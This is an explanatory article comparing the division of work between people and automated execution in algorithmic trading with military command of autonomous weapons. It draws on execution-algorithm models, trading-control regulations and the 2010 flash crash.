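# Automated execution and human strategy in algorithmic trading as a model for military command

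## What is being compared, and who has compared it?

In algorithmic trading, computer programs place orders in financial markets following people's instructions. For example, a fund manager may decide to sell a large holding of shares. Offering them all at once would drive the price down, so a program splits the sale into thousands of small orders and places them over several hours. Some weapons work in a similar way. When a commander decides to defend a sector of sea, a warship's crew can switch its gun to automatic mode, and the gun then fires at incoming missiles without further approval. In both cases, a machine carries out a person's large decision by making many small ones, faster than any person could.

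Armed forces are working out how much of combat to give to machines. People who study that question are interested in finance because trading firms automated earlier. For years, the firms' programs have competed against rivals' programs, with money at stake and at speeds no person can follow, while people have chosen strategies, set limits and kept the power to stop the programs.

### The basic terms

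Execution means carrying out a decision to buy or sell by choosing the timing, size, price and venue of each order. An execution algorithm is a program that does this for one large order by splitting it into many small ones. Before starting it, a person sets parameters such as its speed, a price limit and a share of the market's volume. In a trading firm, strategy means choosing what to buy and sell, on what grounds, and how much money to risk.

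High-frequency trading goes further, in that a firm's own programs choose and place trades within milliseconds or less. They hold what they buy only briefly. People choose the strategy the programs follow and set risk limits, which cap order size, position or loss, but they don't choose individual trades. A firm usually also has a kill switch, which cancels its open orders and stops it from sending new ones. Exchanges add circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far too fast.

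On the military side, an engagement is a single use of force against a target, from selecting it to striking it. Officers commonly divide war into three levels. At the tactical level, units fight engagements and battles. At the operational level, commanders arrange forces and actions into a campaign, deciding which sector to hold, where to attack and in what order. This work is called operational command. At the strategic level, governments decide what a war is for and whether to fight it. A trading firm's "strategy" has more in common with a campaign than with national strategy, because traders choose where and how to commit resources in pursuit of an aim, a return on capital, that investors or owners have already given them.

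People in both fields also consider the person's role in relation to the machine. Paul Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon and then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) sets out the three usual categories. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then stops until a person approves the next step. With a human on the loop, the machine carries on unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can watch the machine and intervene in time. A broker who confirms every order is in the loop, and a fund manager who watches an execution algorithm run is on the loop.

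The comparison between the fund manager and the ship's gun is inexact. The manager has decided how much to sell, and the program decides only how to sell it. The ship's crew has authorised a type of target, without knowing how many missiles will come, or whether any will. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) describes the US Navy's version of such a gun, the Close-In Weapon System. A person decides when to put it in automatic mode, and it then engages whatever it detects as a target, friend or enemy. This is closer to high-frequency trading, where a firm authorises a type of trade and the programs find opportunities to make it. An execution algorithm is more like a cruise missile flying to coordinates that a person has entered.

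### The comparison as a warning

The comparison predates the market crash that made it familiar. The futurist Jamais Cascio drew it in August 2009 in *Autonomy Without Intelligence?*, a column for the magazine *Fast Company*. Cascio described trading software that took over one decision after another from the trader, in an arms race with other traders' software. Cascio wrote that military robots still worked at human speed, since the controllers of a Reaper drone might take as much as a minute to decide whether to fire, leaving the computer idle for millions of cycles. Self-Aware Systems' *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013) made the same comparison, describing high-frequency trading as the most time-sensitive use of computers in the economy and military conflict as the place where the pressure to remove people is strongest. The worry in both was that competitors who wait for a person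 to decide will lose to those who don't.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by nearly a tenth and largely recovered, all in about half an hour. The event became known as the flash crash, a term now used for any steep price fall that largely reverses within minutes in a market where most orders are automated. It also changed the argument by giving writers a case in which several programs, each following its instructions, together produced a result that none of their owners wanted.

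Velez-Green (2015), then a research intern at Scharre's think tank, applied the case to weapons in Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, an essay timed for a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. The essay warned of a "flash war", an escalation between opposing automated forces that moves too fast for people to stop. Its simplest example was from Amazon, where the price of a textbook on fly genetics passed $23.6 million in April 2011. One bookseller's program always set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, while the other's program always set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in some 52 rounds. Neither rule was faulty by itself, and a risk limit in either program, such as a $1,000 price ceiling, would have ended the spiral.

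Velez-Green thought the danger was especially acute in computer networks. If two countries both had defences that automatically traced an intrusion and struck back at its source, a single attempt to steal data would set off a series of counterattacks, which could spread to new networks before anyone had made a decision.

Scharre gives the fullest version of the warning in his 2016 report and explains why testing cannot remove the danger. Trading firms keep their algorithms secret from one another, and armies will too, so nobody can test beforehand how the systems will interact. An adversary who learns how a system behaves can also exploit it, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. Nuclear plant engineers face neither problem, because everyone running the plant wants it to run safely. Scharre repeated the argument for a wider audience in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), an article in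 *Foreign Policy*, and in the book *Army of None*, adding each time that no authority can halt a war.

In a 2018 talk on *Army of None*, however, its author, Scharre, limited the claim. Scharre called a flash war between physical weapons "probably not that plausible" because ships and aircraft take time to move and people could at least begin to react. Scharre thought the danger was much greater in cyberspace, where systems can act on each other within milliseconds.

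Later warnings are broader. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario where several nations automate their defences and an error in one system sets off attacks and counterattacks too fast for people to interrupt. It adds that the market soon recovered in 2010, but a country might not recover from such a conflict. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) extends the scenario to automated missile retaliation. Scharre's objection applies to both works. It weakens as weapons get faster and distances get shorter, but neither work describes a physical exchange as fast as market trading.

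*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a different lesson from the same day, about how gradually firms handed over control. The crash took minutes, but the move to automated trading that led to it had taken years, and nobody had ever made a single decision to do without people.

Another version of the warning does not involve automatic weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley, three serving US officers, opened their article in the military journal *PRISM* with a fictional war between the United States and China. Each side has an AI system that analyses intelligence and recommends action, and each has barred its system from authorising lethal force. China, however, has connected its system directly to logistics, cyber defences, satellites and power supply, so that these can prepare automatically. A Chinese vessel sinks after colliding with a fishing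 boat at 4.35 in the morning. The Chinese preparations begin, the American system classifies them as signs of an attack, and American leaders order a show of force. The Chinese system classifies that order as preparation for a strike and recommends striking first. Chinese leaders agree at 5.20, and by 6.24 a limited nuclear exchange has killed millions.

People made every lethal decision in that story, but they relied on a machine's account of the facts, with only minutes to decide and no way to check it. The officers draw a parallel with the hedge fund manager Man Group, which at first quarantined an AI trading system because its engineers could not explain its trades, then adopted it widely after test runs made steady profits.

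The story is invented, but a similar, milder event may since have happened. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, relays a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that it "almost started a war". If the account is right, the error came through advice to people and did not require a weapon to act on its own.

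### The comparison as a design model

Exchanges and regulators tightened the safeguards after 2010, and automated trading continued. A smaller group of writers therefore treats finance as a model to copy.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton (2025), in *Preventing a flash war*, make the case most directly. They are an infantry battalion commander, a mathematician who had worked as a quantitative analyst at an investment firm, and a lecturer in military ethics who had been both a bond trader and an artilleryman. Their essay first warns of a flash war, then turns to how regulators responded to a market crash. They argue that trading algorithms now operate within guardrails without losing their competitive edge, and that military systems could do the same, with an automatic pause modelled on the circuit breaker. They also expect such limits to make adoption faster, since commanders will only use systems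 that they trust not to start a catastrophe. In support, they claim that post-crash controls strengthened the standing of US markets, but they offer no measurement of this effect.

In their essay, they are much less hopeful about human oversight than people who call for a human in the loop usually are. They write that an officer with a few minutes to answer a reported invasion would probably defer to the machine, and that stepping in could even make an escalation worse. For control, they look to a limit that takes effect without anyone having to react. Accounts of finance describe a similar shift. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, a personal newsletter, meelod points out that nobody can approve every order in fast markets, so people exercise control before and around execution, by approving strategies and setting limits.

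Some military writers have arrived at the same division of labour without mentioning markets. In *The Autonomous Battlefield*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) expect machines to take over sensing, targeting, movement, timing and striking. David Petraeus is a retired US general who commanded the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In their view, commanders still set the intent and limits and remain accountable, and only people judge when to escalate and whether a strike serves its political purpose. Their reason is jamming as much as speed. In Ukraine, operators launch drones knowing they will lose the control link within minutes, so they must give the drones all their instructions beforehand.

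The warning and the design model can both be right, because a market can suffer flash crashes and still work well on most days. The disagreement is over how much harm a rare failure does. The trading record is a poor guide to that harm in war, because a mistaken strike can't be cancelled afterwards the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade.

### The proposition and what it depends on

As a design, the comparison amounts to the claim that machines can be given the fast, small decisions while people keep the slow, large ones. That claim holds only if three things are true.

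- People can fix the large decision in advance, in terms that a machine can follow.
- The small decisions stay small, both singly and added together.
- Someone can stop the process in time.

A fund manager can often specify a sale with a few numbers, such as the quantity of shares, the deadline and the minimum price. Petraeus and Flanagan want commanders to write similarly specific orders, with geographic boundaries, time limits, permitted targets, prohibited actions and conditions for aborting. In their example, a commander lets machines strike armoured vehicles inside a defined corridor but requires a person to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. SYNTHComm, a proposal published in Breaking Defense (2026), would translate a commander's authority into constraints and numerical weights that govern the machine throughout a mission.

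Such orders cover only what their writer foresaw. Scharre's report describes an episode from the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, in which the crew of an American F-15E guided a weapon towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds from impact, the picture from the weapon's nose cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. A machine ordered not to hit churches would have spared the building only if it had recognised it as a church, and the planners who supplied the coordinates believed they were those of a radar. Scharre therefore treats prediction as half of control, meaning that operators need to know how a system will behave where they use it and under what conditions it will fail.

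Automated decisions that are minor on their own can have large effects together, as when many small orders move a market or many quick engagements set the pace of a campaign. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) says that faster decisions by individual weapons could add up to a faster tempo at the operational level, which would leave commanders less time for the strategic decisions that are meant to stay with them. The paper also says that autonomous systems might allow more time for decisions in some crises.

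The harm from a single action is generally harder to limit in war than in trading. A risk limit can keep any one order small because orders come in quantities, but military engagements have no such common measure. One shot at the wrong ship may matter more than a month of fighting, and neither a cap on ammunition nor a boundary on a map can identify that shot in advance.

Machines may also go from making small decisions to making large ones. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a paper by a company that sells such systems to the Pentagon, recommends moving commanders from in the loop to on the loop. AI agents would interpret events first and propose courses of action, while people "set intent, apply judgment, and own the risk". This formally leaves the large decision with a person, as did the arrangement for the fictional leaders in *PRISM*.

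Scharre argues that the damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. A faster machine does more harm in the same time, so it has to be stopped sooner. Human approval did not prevent US Patriot air defence batteries from shooting down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. But Scharre argues that the crews could then halt the system, while a fully autonomous Patriot might have gone on firing at friendly aircraft.

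That argument holds only if a person has enough time to understand what is going wrong. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that in combat a last-moment human override is the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's error, because time is short, information is poor and the act is often irreversible. Scharre concedes something similar in a footnote about chess. At the time of the report, a person working with a computer could improve on the computer's play in a slow game, but with only 30 to 60 seconds a move the person added nothing and might introduce mistakes.

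Stopping an automated system too soon can also endanger the side that does it. In Velez-Green's example of two countries whose networks are striking back at each other, the operators on one side might see early what is happening and be able to switch off their own system. But the first country to do so would be vulnerable to the other.

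## How do trading firms divide work between people and machines?

Suppose a fund owns one million shares in a company, worth $50 each, and wants to sell them all within five trading days. About five million of the company's shares are traded on a normal day. Almgren and Chriss (1999) used this order as a test case in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* to work out how fast to sell. In practice, several people and machines handle the order before it reaches the exchange, and the time for each decision shrinks from weeks to milliseconds.

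### From the decision to the last sale

1. A portfolio manager decides to sell, often after days or weeks of work on the company's prospects, and fixes the number of shares and the deadline.
2. A trader at the fund spends some minutes deciding how to sell. The trader picks a broker and one of the broker's execution algorithms, then enters the parameters. These might be a start and end time, a minimum price of $48 and a ceiling of 10 percent of the market's volume.
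3. The algorithm works out a schedule in less than a second. If it spreads the order evenly, it has to sell 200,000 shares a day, or about 2,560 in every five minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day.
4. Within each five minutes, the algorithm chooses the size, price and venue of every small order, which traders call a child order. It can offer 200 shares slightly above the highest price that buyers are bidding and wait, or it can accept that price and sell at once. It makes and revises these choices in milliseconds.
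5. The broker's gateway, the last computer an order passes through before the exchange, compares the child order with preset limits and blocks it if it breaks one. This takes a small fraction of a second.
6. The exchange's computer matches the order with a buyer and reports the sale, which traders call a fill. The algorithm subtracts the fill from the remaining total and continues.
7. The trader follows progress on a screen and can change the parameters, pause the algorithm or cancel the order. Noticing a problem and acting on it takes a person seconds at best, and often minutes.

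An order to sell a million shares takes 5,000 sales if the average fill is 200 shares. People choose the quantity, deadline and limits, but not the individual sales. Once the algorithm is running, they contribute mainly by noticing when conditions have changed. A specialist quoted in FX Algo News, a trade publication on currency trading, says that nobody can predict the next ten minutes, but that people are good at judging what is happening now and advising a client to speed up or slow down.

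### The standard execution algorithms

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, surveyed users and providers of execution algorithms in currency markets for its report *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020). It defines these algorithms as programs whose only purpose is to carry out a trade of a fixed size as well as possible.

The simplest execution algorithm spreads an order evenly over time. Traders call it TWAP, for time-weighted average price, because its result should come close to the average price over the period. The trader supplies only a quantity, a start time and an end time. Because TWAP sells as much in a quiet five minutes as in a busy one, it can move the price further when the market is quiet. Regular orders are also easy for other traders to spot, so providers usually vary the timing and size a little. They do this in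 different ways, and the specialist in FX Algo News warns that one bank's TWAP may differ slightly from another's, so identical parameters may produce different behaviour at two brokers.

A second kind of algorithm tracks the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which weights each trade's price by its size. If 3,000 shares trade at $50.00 and 1,000 at $49.90, the VWAP is $49.975. To get close to this average, the algorithm sells more when a forecast based on past days shows a busy market. If a tenth of the day's trading normally takes place in the first half hour, it sells 20,000 of the day's 200,000 shares then. In a midday half hour that normally has 4 percent of the trading, it sells 8,000. The order finishes on time, but on an unusual day the forecast is wrong and the algorithm trades too much at some hours and too little at others.

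A third kind uses the market's actual volume. The trader sets a participation rate, and the algorithm applies a simple rule in each interval:

child order = participation rate × market volume in the interval

Five million shares a day is about 64,000 in an average five minutes. At a rate of 10 percent, the algorithm sells 6,400 in that time. If the market slows to 20,000 shares, it sells 2,000, and if news raises trading to 400,000, it sells 40,000. In practice it may split each amount further. The broker also has to define market volume. If the figure includes the algorithm's own sales, a 10 percent rate means selling one share for every nine that others trade.

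The volume rule adapts to trading volume without a forecast, but it doesn't guarantee that the order will finish by a deadline. The million shares would take two days to sell at normal volume and four if volume halved. The formula also doesn't include price, so unless the trader adds a price limit, the algorithm sells faster whenever trading gets heavier, even if trading is heavy because the price is collapsing.

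The three most popular algorithmic strategies among investors in US shares in 2020 were implementation shortfall, VWAP and "dark only", which sends orders only to venues that don't display them publicly, according to Greenwich (2021), a research firm that surveys investors. Implementation shortfall accounted for 20 percent of the volume that investors traded through algorithms, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The term means the difference between what the shares were worth when the manager decided to sell and what the sale brought in. Almgren and Chriss showed how algorithms of this type can keep that difference small.

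### The person chooses λ and the machine derives the schedule

When a fund sells shares quickly, it pushes the price down. Selling slowly avoids this, but the price may equally rise or fall for unrelated reasons before the fund finishes. This makes the result less certain, though it doesn't make slow selling cost more on average.

Almgren and Chriss express this as a single quantity to minimise:

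E + λV

E is the expected cost of the sale and V is its variance, a measure of how widely the actual cost may scatter around E. λ (lambda) is the seller's aversion to risk, measured as the dollars of extra expected cost the seller will accept to remove one unit of variance. This number can't be calculated from market data. Almgren and Chriss say that how to weigh the uncertainty is partly subjective and depends on the trader.

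Once somebody has chosen λ, the formula allows only one best schedule. The number of shares still unsold at time *t*, out of an initial holding *X* with a deadline *T*, is

x(t) = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT)

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, a standard function built from exponentials. The number κ (kappa) is roughly √(λσ²/η), where σ is the share's volatility and η measures how far the seller's own trading lowers the price. Almgren and Lorenz (2006), in *Adaptive Arrival Price*, call κ the "urgency". A higher λ or a more volatile share raises it, and the algorithm then sells more at the start. A higher η lowers it.

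For the test case, Almgren and Chriss assumed a daily volatility of 95 cents and a gap of 12.5 cents between the best buying and selling prices. They also assumed that each 1 percent of the market's daily volume that the fund sells in a day lowers the price it receives that day by another 12.5 cents, and added a smaller permanent effect. With one sale a day, their equations give these schedules (in rounded figures):

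| λ (per dollar) | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Expected cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | $662,500 | $1,041,000 |
| 0.000001 | 458,000 | 252,000 | 142,000 | 86,000 | 62,000 | $911,000 | $603,000 |
| 0.000002 | 571,000 | 246,000 | 107,000 | 49,000 | 28,000 | $1,141,000 | $449,000 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in dollars, which makes it easier to read. A trader who doesn't mind risk sets λ to zero and gets equal daily sales. A trader with a λ of one millionth sells nearly half on the first day, paying about $249,000 more on average to cut the standard deviation by about $437,000. Selling everything on the first day would remove the risk altogether in this model, at an expected cost of about $2.56 million, or 5 percent of the holding's value. (The 12.5-cent gap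 dates from a time when US shares traded in fractions of a dollar. Heavily traded shares now usually have a gap of a cent or two, so the amounts would be smaller today.)

Raising λ, the trader's risk aversion, from zero to one ten-millionth adds only about $7,600 to the expected cost and cuts its standard deviation by about $79,000. Almgren and Chriss conclude that any risk-averse trader should sell somewhat faster at the start than at the end.

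Few people have a feel for a number like 0.000001, so Almgren and Chriss also describe how to choose a schedule by comparing bad outcomes. In their model, the cost has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding about $2.37 million under the first schedule, $1.90 million under the second and $1.88 million under the third. A trader who cares mainly about that figure gains a lot by moving from the first schedule to the second, but almost nothing more by moving to the third.

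This division of work between human and machine is about as clear as any in trading. The trader expresses a preference as a single number, λ, and the algorithm calculates the schedule from it. But the schedule also depends on σ and η, which the broker's analysts estimate from past trading, and Almgren and Chriss say that η is difficult to estimate. If the analysts' estimate of η is too low, the algorithm sells faster than it should for the trader's λ, even though the trader set λ correctly and the program worked as designed.

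The model also shows why a person can leave the schedule alone for most of the sale. Almgren and Chriss prove that if price movements are random and past movements don't help predict future ones, recalculating the schedule halfway through gives the rest of the original schedule. A price fall on Tuesday is therefore no reason to change Wednesday's plan. If the company is due to announce its earnings on Wednesday, the algorithm can follow one schedule until then and switch to another that depends on the result, but they leave the trader to judge which result has occurred. To allow for events that nobody expects, they suggest setting σ higher than past trading justifies, which makes the algorithm sell sooner. They also advise traders to watch the market so that they can react quickly if such an event occurs.

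Almgren and Lorenz found a way to automate some of the trader's reactions to price changes as well. Before trading starts, the trader fixes a rule that speeds up the sale after the price has moved in the trader's favour and slows it down after the price has moved against. Early gains then offset the extra cost of trading fast, which makes the total cost less variable. The trader may not change the rule later, even if they would by then prefer another. Almgren and Lorenz call this the "Dr. Strangelove" strategy, after the film in which a doomsday device goes off automatically and nobody can stop it. They advise against using the strategy without extensive tests, because it could lose far more than it saves if prices have momentum, meaning that a fall tends to lead to further falls.

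### Market making, where the program also decides whether to trade

An execution algorithm with an order to sell can't switch to buying, and it stops when it has sold the last share. The BIS report contrasts it with market-making algorithms, which have no order to complete. A market maker simultaneously offers to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices and profits from the difference. Much high-frequency trading is market making.

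Suppose a market-making program bids $49.99 for the shares that the fund is selling and offers them at $50.01. Each time it buys 500 shares and sells them again, the firm earns $10. But the program may keep buying while the price falls. If it holds 5,000 shares when the price drops by a dollar, the firm loses $5,000, the profit from 500 round trips. A typical program therefore lowers both its prices as its holding grows, which attracts buyers and puts off sellers. It stops buying when it reaches its position limit, and it may also withdraw its offers when prices become erratic. It can make each of these choices in well under a millisecond.

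When the fund's algorithm sells 200 shares at $49.99, the buyer may well be a market-making firm's program. Someone at the fund decided to sell shares in that company this week, but nobody at the market-making firm decided to buy them. People there chose or wrote the model that predicts prices, estimated its parameters from past data, picked the markets the program may trade in, and set limits on its positions and losses. They may revise these choices every few months or several times a day, but they are always setting rules for future trades.

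Firms therefore divide the work between people and machines differently. At the fund, people choose the trade and the machine determines how to carry it out. The market-making firm's machine selects the trades itself, under conditions that people set. Some firms reverse the fund's arrangement by using a model to select what to buy and having a person place the order.

European law makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) separates investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which place the orders once a person or program has decided. A market-making program does both. The regulation exempts an algorithm from its testing requirements only if the algorithm makes investment decisions and a person carries them out by non-automated means.

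The exemption shows that the regulators were much more concerned about machines that act on a market and may disrupt it than about machines that give a person bad advice. In the fictional war in *PRISM*, machines only recommended action and people gave every lethal order. A military version of the European rule with the same exemption would not have required anyone to test those machines.

### The checks around the algorithm

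In both kinds of firm, the algorithm operates alongside other people and other programs. The European regulation, known to traders as RTS 6 (short for regulatory technical standard), covers an algorithm from development to shutdown. The UK has kept its own version since leaving the EU, set out in *MiFID RTS 6* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's market regulator.

The main US rule, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), focuses on the point where a firm's orders reach the exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers send orders through their connection.

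The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes what firms do in practice under such rules. The FCA examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, by reading their annual self-assessments, requesting data and meeting them. The sample is small, and much of the evidence came from the firms themselves. The FCA found weaknesses, mainly in documentation, testing and the expertise of compliance staff, who check that a firm follows the rules.

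Under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise an algorithm before a firm starts using it or substantially changes it. The firm must also record when each material change to the software was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. Many firms in the FCA review went further and kept a detailed inventory of their algorithms, listing each one's intended behaviour, owner, approved operators and markets. Many also required several departments to approve a new algorithm, and in some of these firms compliance staff questioned the developers closely about how it would behave. In the US, people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms must register with FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, under a rule listed among the guidance in FINRA's *Market Access Rule*.

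Firms then test the algorithm, which the European Commission requires them to do on systems separate from the ones they trade with. They must check that it communicates correctly with the exchange, doesn't behave in unintended ways and still works in a market under stress. Once a year, they must also test whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. Some firms that the FCA reviewed replayed historical periods of market stress, some invented scenarios and some did both. The better ones added each new episode of turmoil to their test data soon after it happened. However much data a replay uses, the other traders in it can't react to the algorithm's orders as they would in a live market.

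Firms therefore start new algorithms on a small scale. RTS 6 requires them to set limits before launch on the number of instruments an algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of venues it uses. Its introduction describes these limits as cautious, with closer monitoring while they apply. In the FCA review, firms sent small pilot trades to the live market and scrutinised them before letting the algorithm do more. Many treated an algorithm as new when they moved it to another market, even if it had worked for years in the first.

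Once the algorithm is trading, each order has to pass the gateway. The European Commission requires four checks there:

- a price collar, which blocks orders too far from a set price range
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum number of shares or contracts for each order
- a maximum number of messages, since a faulty program can swamp an exchange with orders and cancellations

A limit of 10,000 shares per child order would stop a program from selling the fund's million shares in one order, but not from sending the same 200-share order 5,000 extra times. To prevent that, the firm also needs a limit on the total. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls that reject orders that would take a customer's or the broker's combined orders past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates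 or exceed price or size limits, whether individually or over a short period.

The US rule requires brokers to keep these controls under their "direct and exclusive control", so a fast-trading customer can't switch off the checks on its own orders. A broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it can't hand over the financial limits, and it remains responsible for everything. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Many firms in the FCA review ran their checks on an internal server so that orders breaking a limit never left the firm.

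Under RTS 6, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a risk control function that doesn't report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must be able to cancel all its open orders immediately. A program that sends an order every millisecond could send 5,000 orders before anyone begins to read the alert. Live monitoring can therefore shorten a failure, but only the automatic checks can prevent its first few thousand orders.

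For the same reason, one of the required controls is automatic. The firm must count how many times an algorithm has applied its strategy, and after a preset number of repetitions the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If the gateway blocks a single order that the firm still wants to send, the firm can override the block only in exceptional circumstances. The risk staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it for that trade only.

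## Who was in control during the 2010 flash crash and later ones?

A firm's gateway checks can't show how other firms' programs will react to its orders, and on 6 May 2010 those reactions mattered a great deal. That September, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published a joint report on the crash. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's main findings and test part of its account against records of every trade in the market where the fall began.

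### A sale with no price limit

That market was the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 on the day of the crash. Fund managers who own shares often sell E-minis as insurance, because the seller gains when shares fall.

A mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held. The following week, Reuters' *Waddell is Mystery Trader in Market Plunge* identified the seller as the money manager Waddell & Reed. According to the joint report, such a customer could ask a broker to negotiate one large trade, enter orders by hand, or use an algorithm, options that differed in how much human judgement they involved. The company chose an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

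The joint report gives this sequence, in New York time:

- **2:32 pm.** The algorithm started selling on a day of unusually volatile prices and few buyers. High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares at the same time, which passed the selling pressure on to the share market.
- **2:41 pm.** The high-frequency firms had built up about 3,300 contracts and began to get rid of them, selling some 2,000 in three minutes. The E-mini fell about 3 percent in four minutes.
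- **2:45:13 pm.** For 14 seconds, high-frequency firms mostly traded with one another. They accounted for more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
- **2:45:28 pm.** Buyers' orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the morning's level. The exchange's computer automatically stopped trading for five seconds.
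- **2:45:33 pm.** Trading resumed, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.
- **About 2:51 pm.** The algorithm sold its last contracts into the rising market.
- **3:08 pm.** The E-mini was almost back to its price before the fall.

Within the previous year, the same company had sold a similar number of contracts by combining manual orders with algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole sale took about 20 minutes this time.

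### Why the algorithm sold faster as buyers disappeared

The algorithm used trading volume to judge how much the market could absorb. This usually works, because heavy trading tends to mean that many investors want to buy. But when a high-frequency firm buys a contract and sells it to another such firm a second later, volume rises although nobody has agreed to keep the contract. The joint report calls this the "hot potato" effect.

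Suppose that other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *m* times, counting the first sale, before it reaches someone who keeps it. If the algorithm sells *s* contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

0.09 × (20,000 + m × s)

Starting from 1,800 contracts, this gives the following sales (rounded to the nearest ten):

| Times each contract changes hands | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
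|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,960 | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2,610 | 2,970 | 3,140 |
| 12 | 1,800 | 3,740 | 5,840 | 8,110 |

If each contract changes hands five times, the rate levels off at about 3,270 contracts a minute. If each changes hands twelve times, the rate keeps rising, because each contract sold causes the algorithm to sell more than one in the following minute. The threshold is 1 ÷ 0.09, or about eleven changes of hands. The example leaves out other traders who sell because the price is falling, and their trades raise the volume further.

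The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, averaging about 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, more than twice as fast. A limit of 1,000 contracts a minute would have made the sale take at least 75 minutes, no matter how often other firms traded the same contracts among themselves.

The joint report traced the start of the crash to an execution algorithm whose parameters a person had chosen, and found that high-frequency trading accelerated a decline already under way. Military writers often describe the crash instead as high-frequency programs setting one another off. The closest military counterpart would be a commander's order that omits a condition for stopping, which machines carry out exactly as written.

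The company had time to intervene. The steep part of the fall began nine minutes after the sale started, and the pause came more than four minutes later. But the algorithm was selling at the rate it had been given, so a trader who only checked that it was following instructions would have found nothing wrong. To see the danger, the trader had to recognise that much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, which a running total of trades does not show. Stopping the algorithm would have removed one large seller, but by 2:45 many other people and programs were selling too.

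### The second collapse, in individual shares

As the E-mini started to recover, the prices of many individual shares were still falling. Programs at many share-trading firms had stopped automatically because prices had moved beyond thresholds the firms had set. The firms had built in these pauses so that traders and risk managers could look at the market before trading again.

According to the joint report, people at each firm then had to judge whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, how much the firm might lose, and whether exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some firms resumed at prices less favourable to their customers or offered to trade fewer shares. A significant number withdrew completely. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could keep up with only part of the market.

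When these firms withdrew, many shares had almost no serious buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at stub quotes, bids as low as one cent that market makers posted to meet a duty to quote and never expected to trade on. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. According to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, shares in the consulting firm Accenture hit their low of one cent at 2:47:54 pm, more than two minutes after the E-mini had resumed trading. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Accenture and some other shares, but their prices kept falling as orders went to other venues, which may have had fewer buyers. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

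At this stage, people at each firm decided whether to trade, but their separate decisions did not give them control of the market. The automatic pauses gave them time to decide, as the designers intended, but no firm could tell whether the others were about to return. Withdrawing was the safest choice for a firm that expected the others to stay away, and prices fell further as more firms withdrew.

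### What the trading accounts show

Kirilenko and colleagues had data that identified the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade during main trading hours from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classified the accounts by behaviour because the E-mini has no official market makers. To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. It also had to finish those days with a net position averaging no more than 5 percent of its daily volume, and to stay close to that position throughout the day. The researchers called the 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. About 189 Market Makers were active on an average day.

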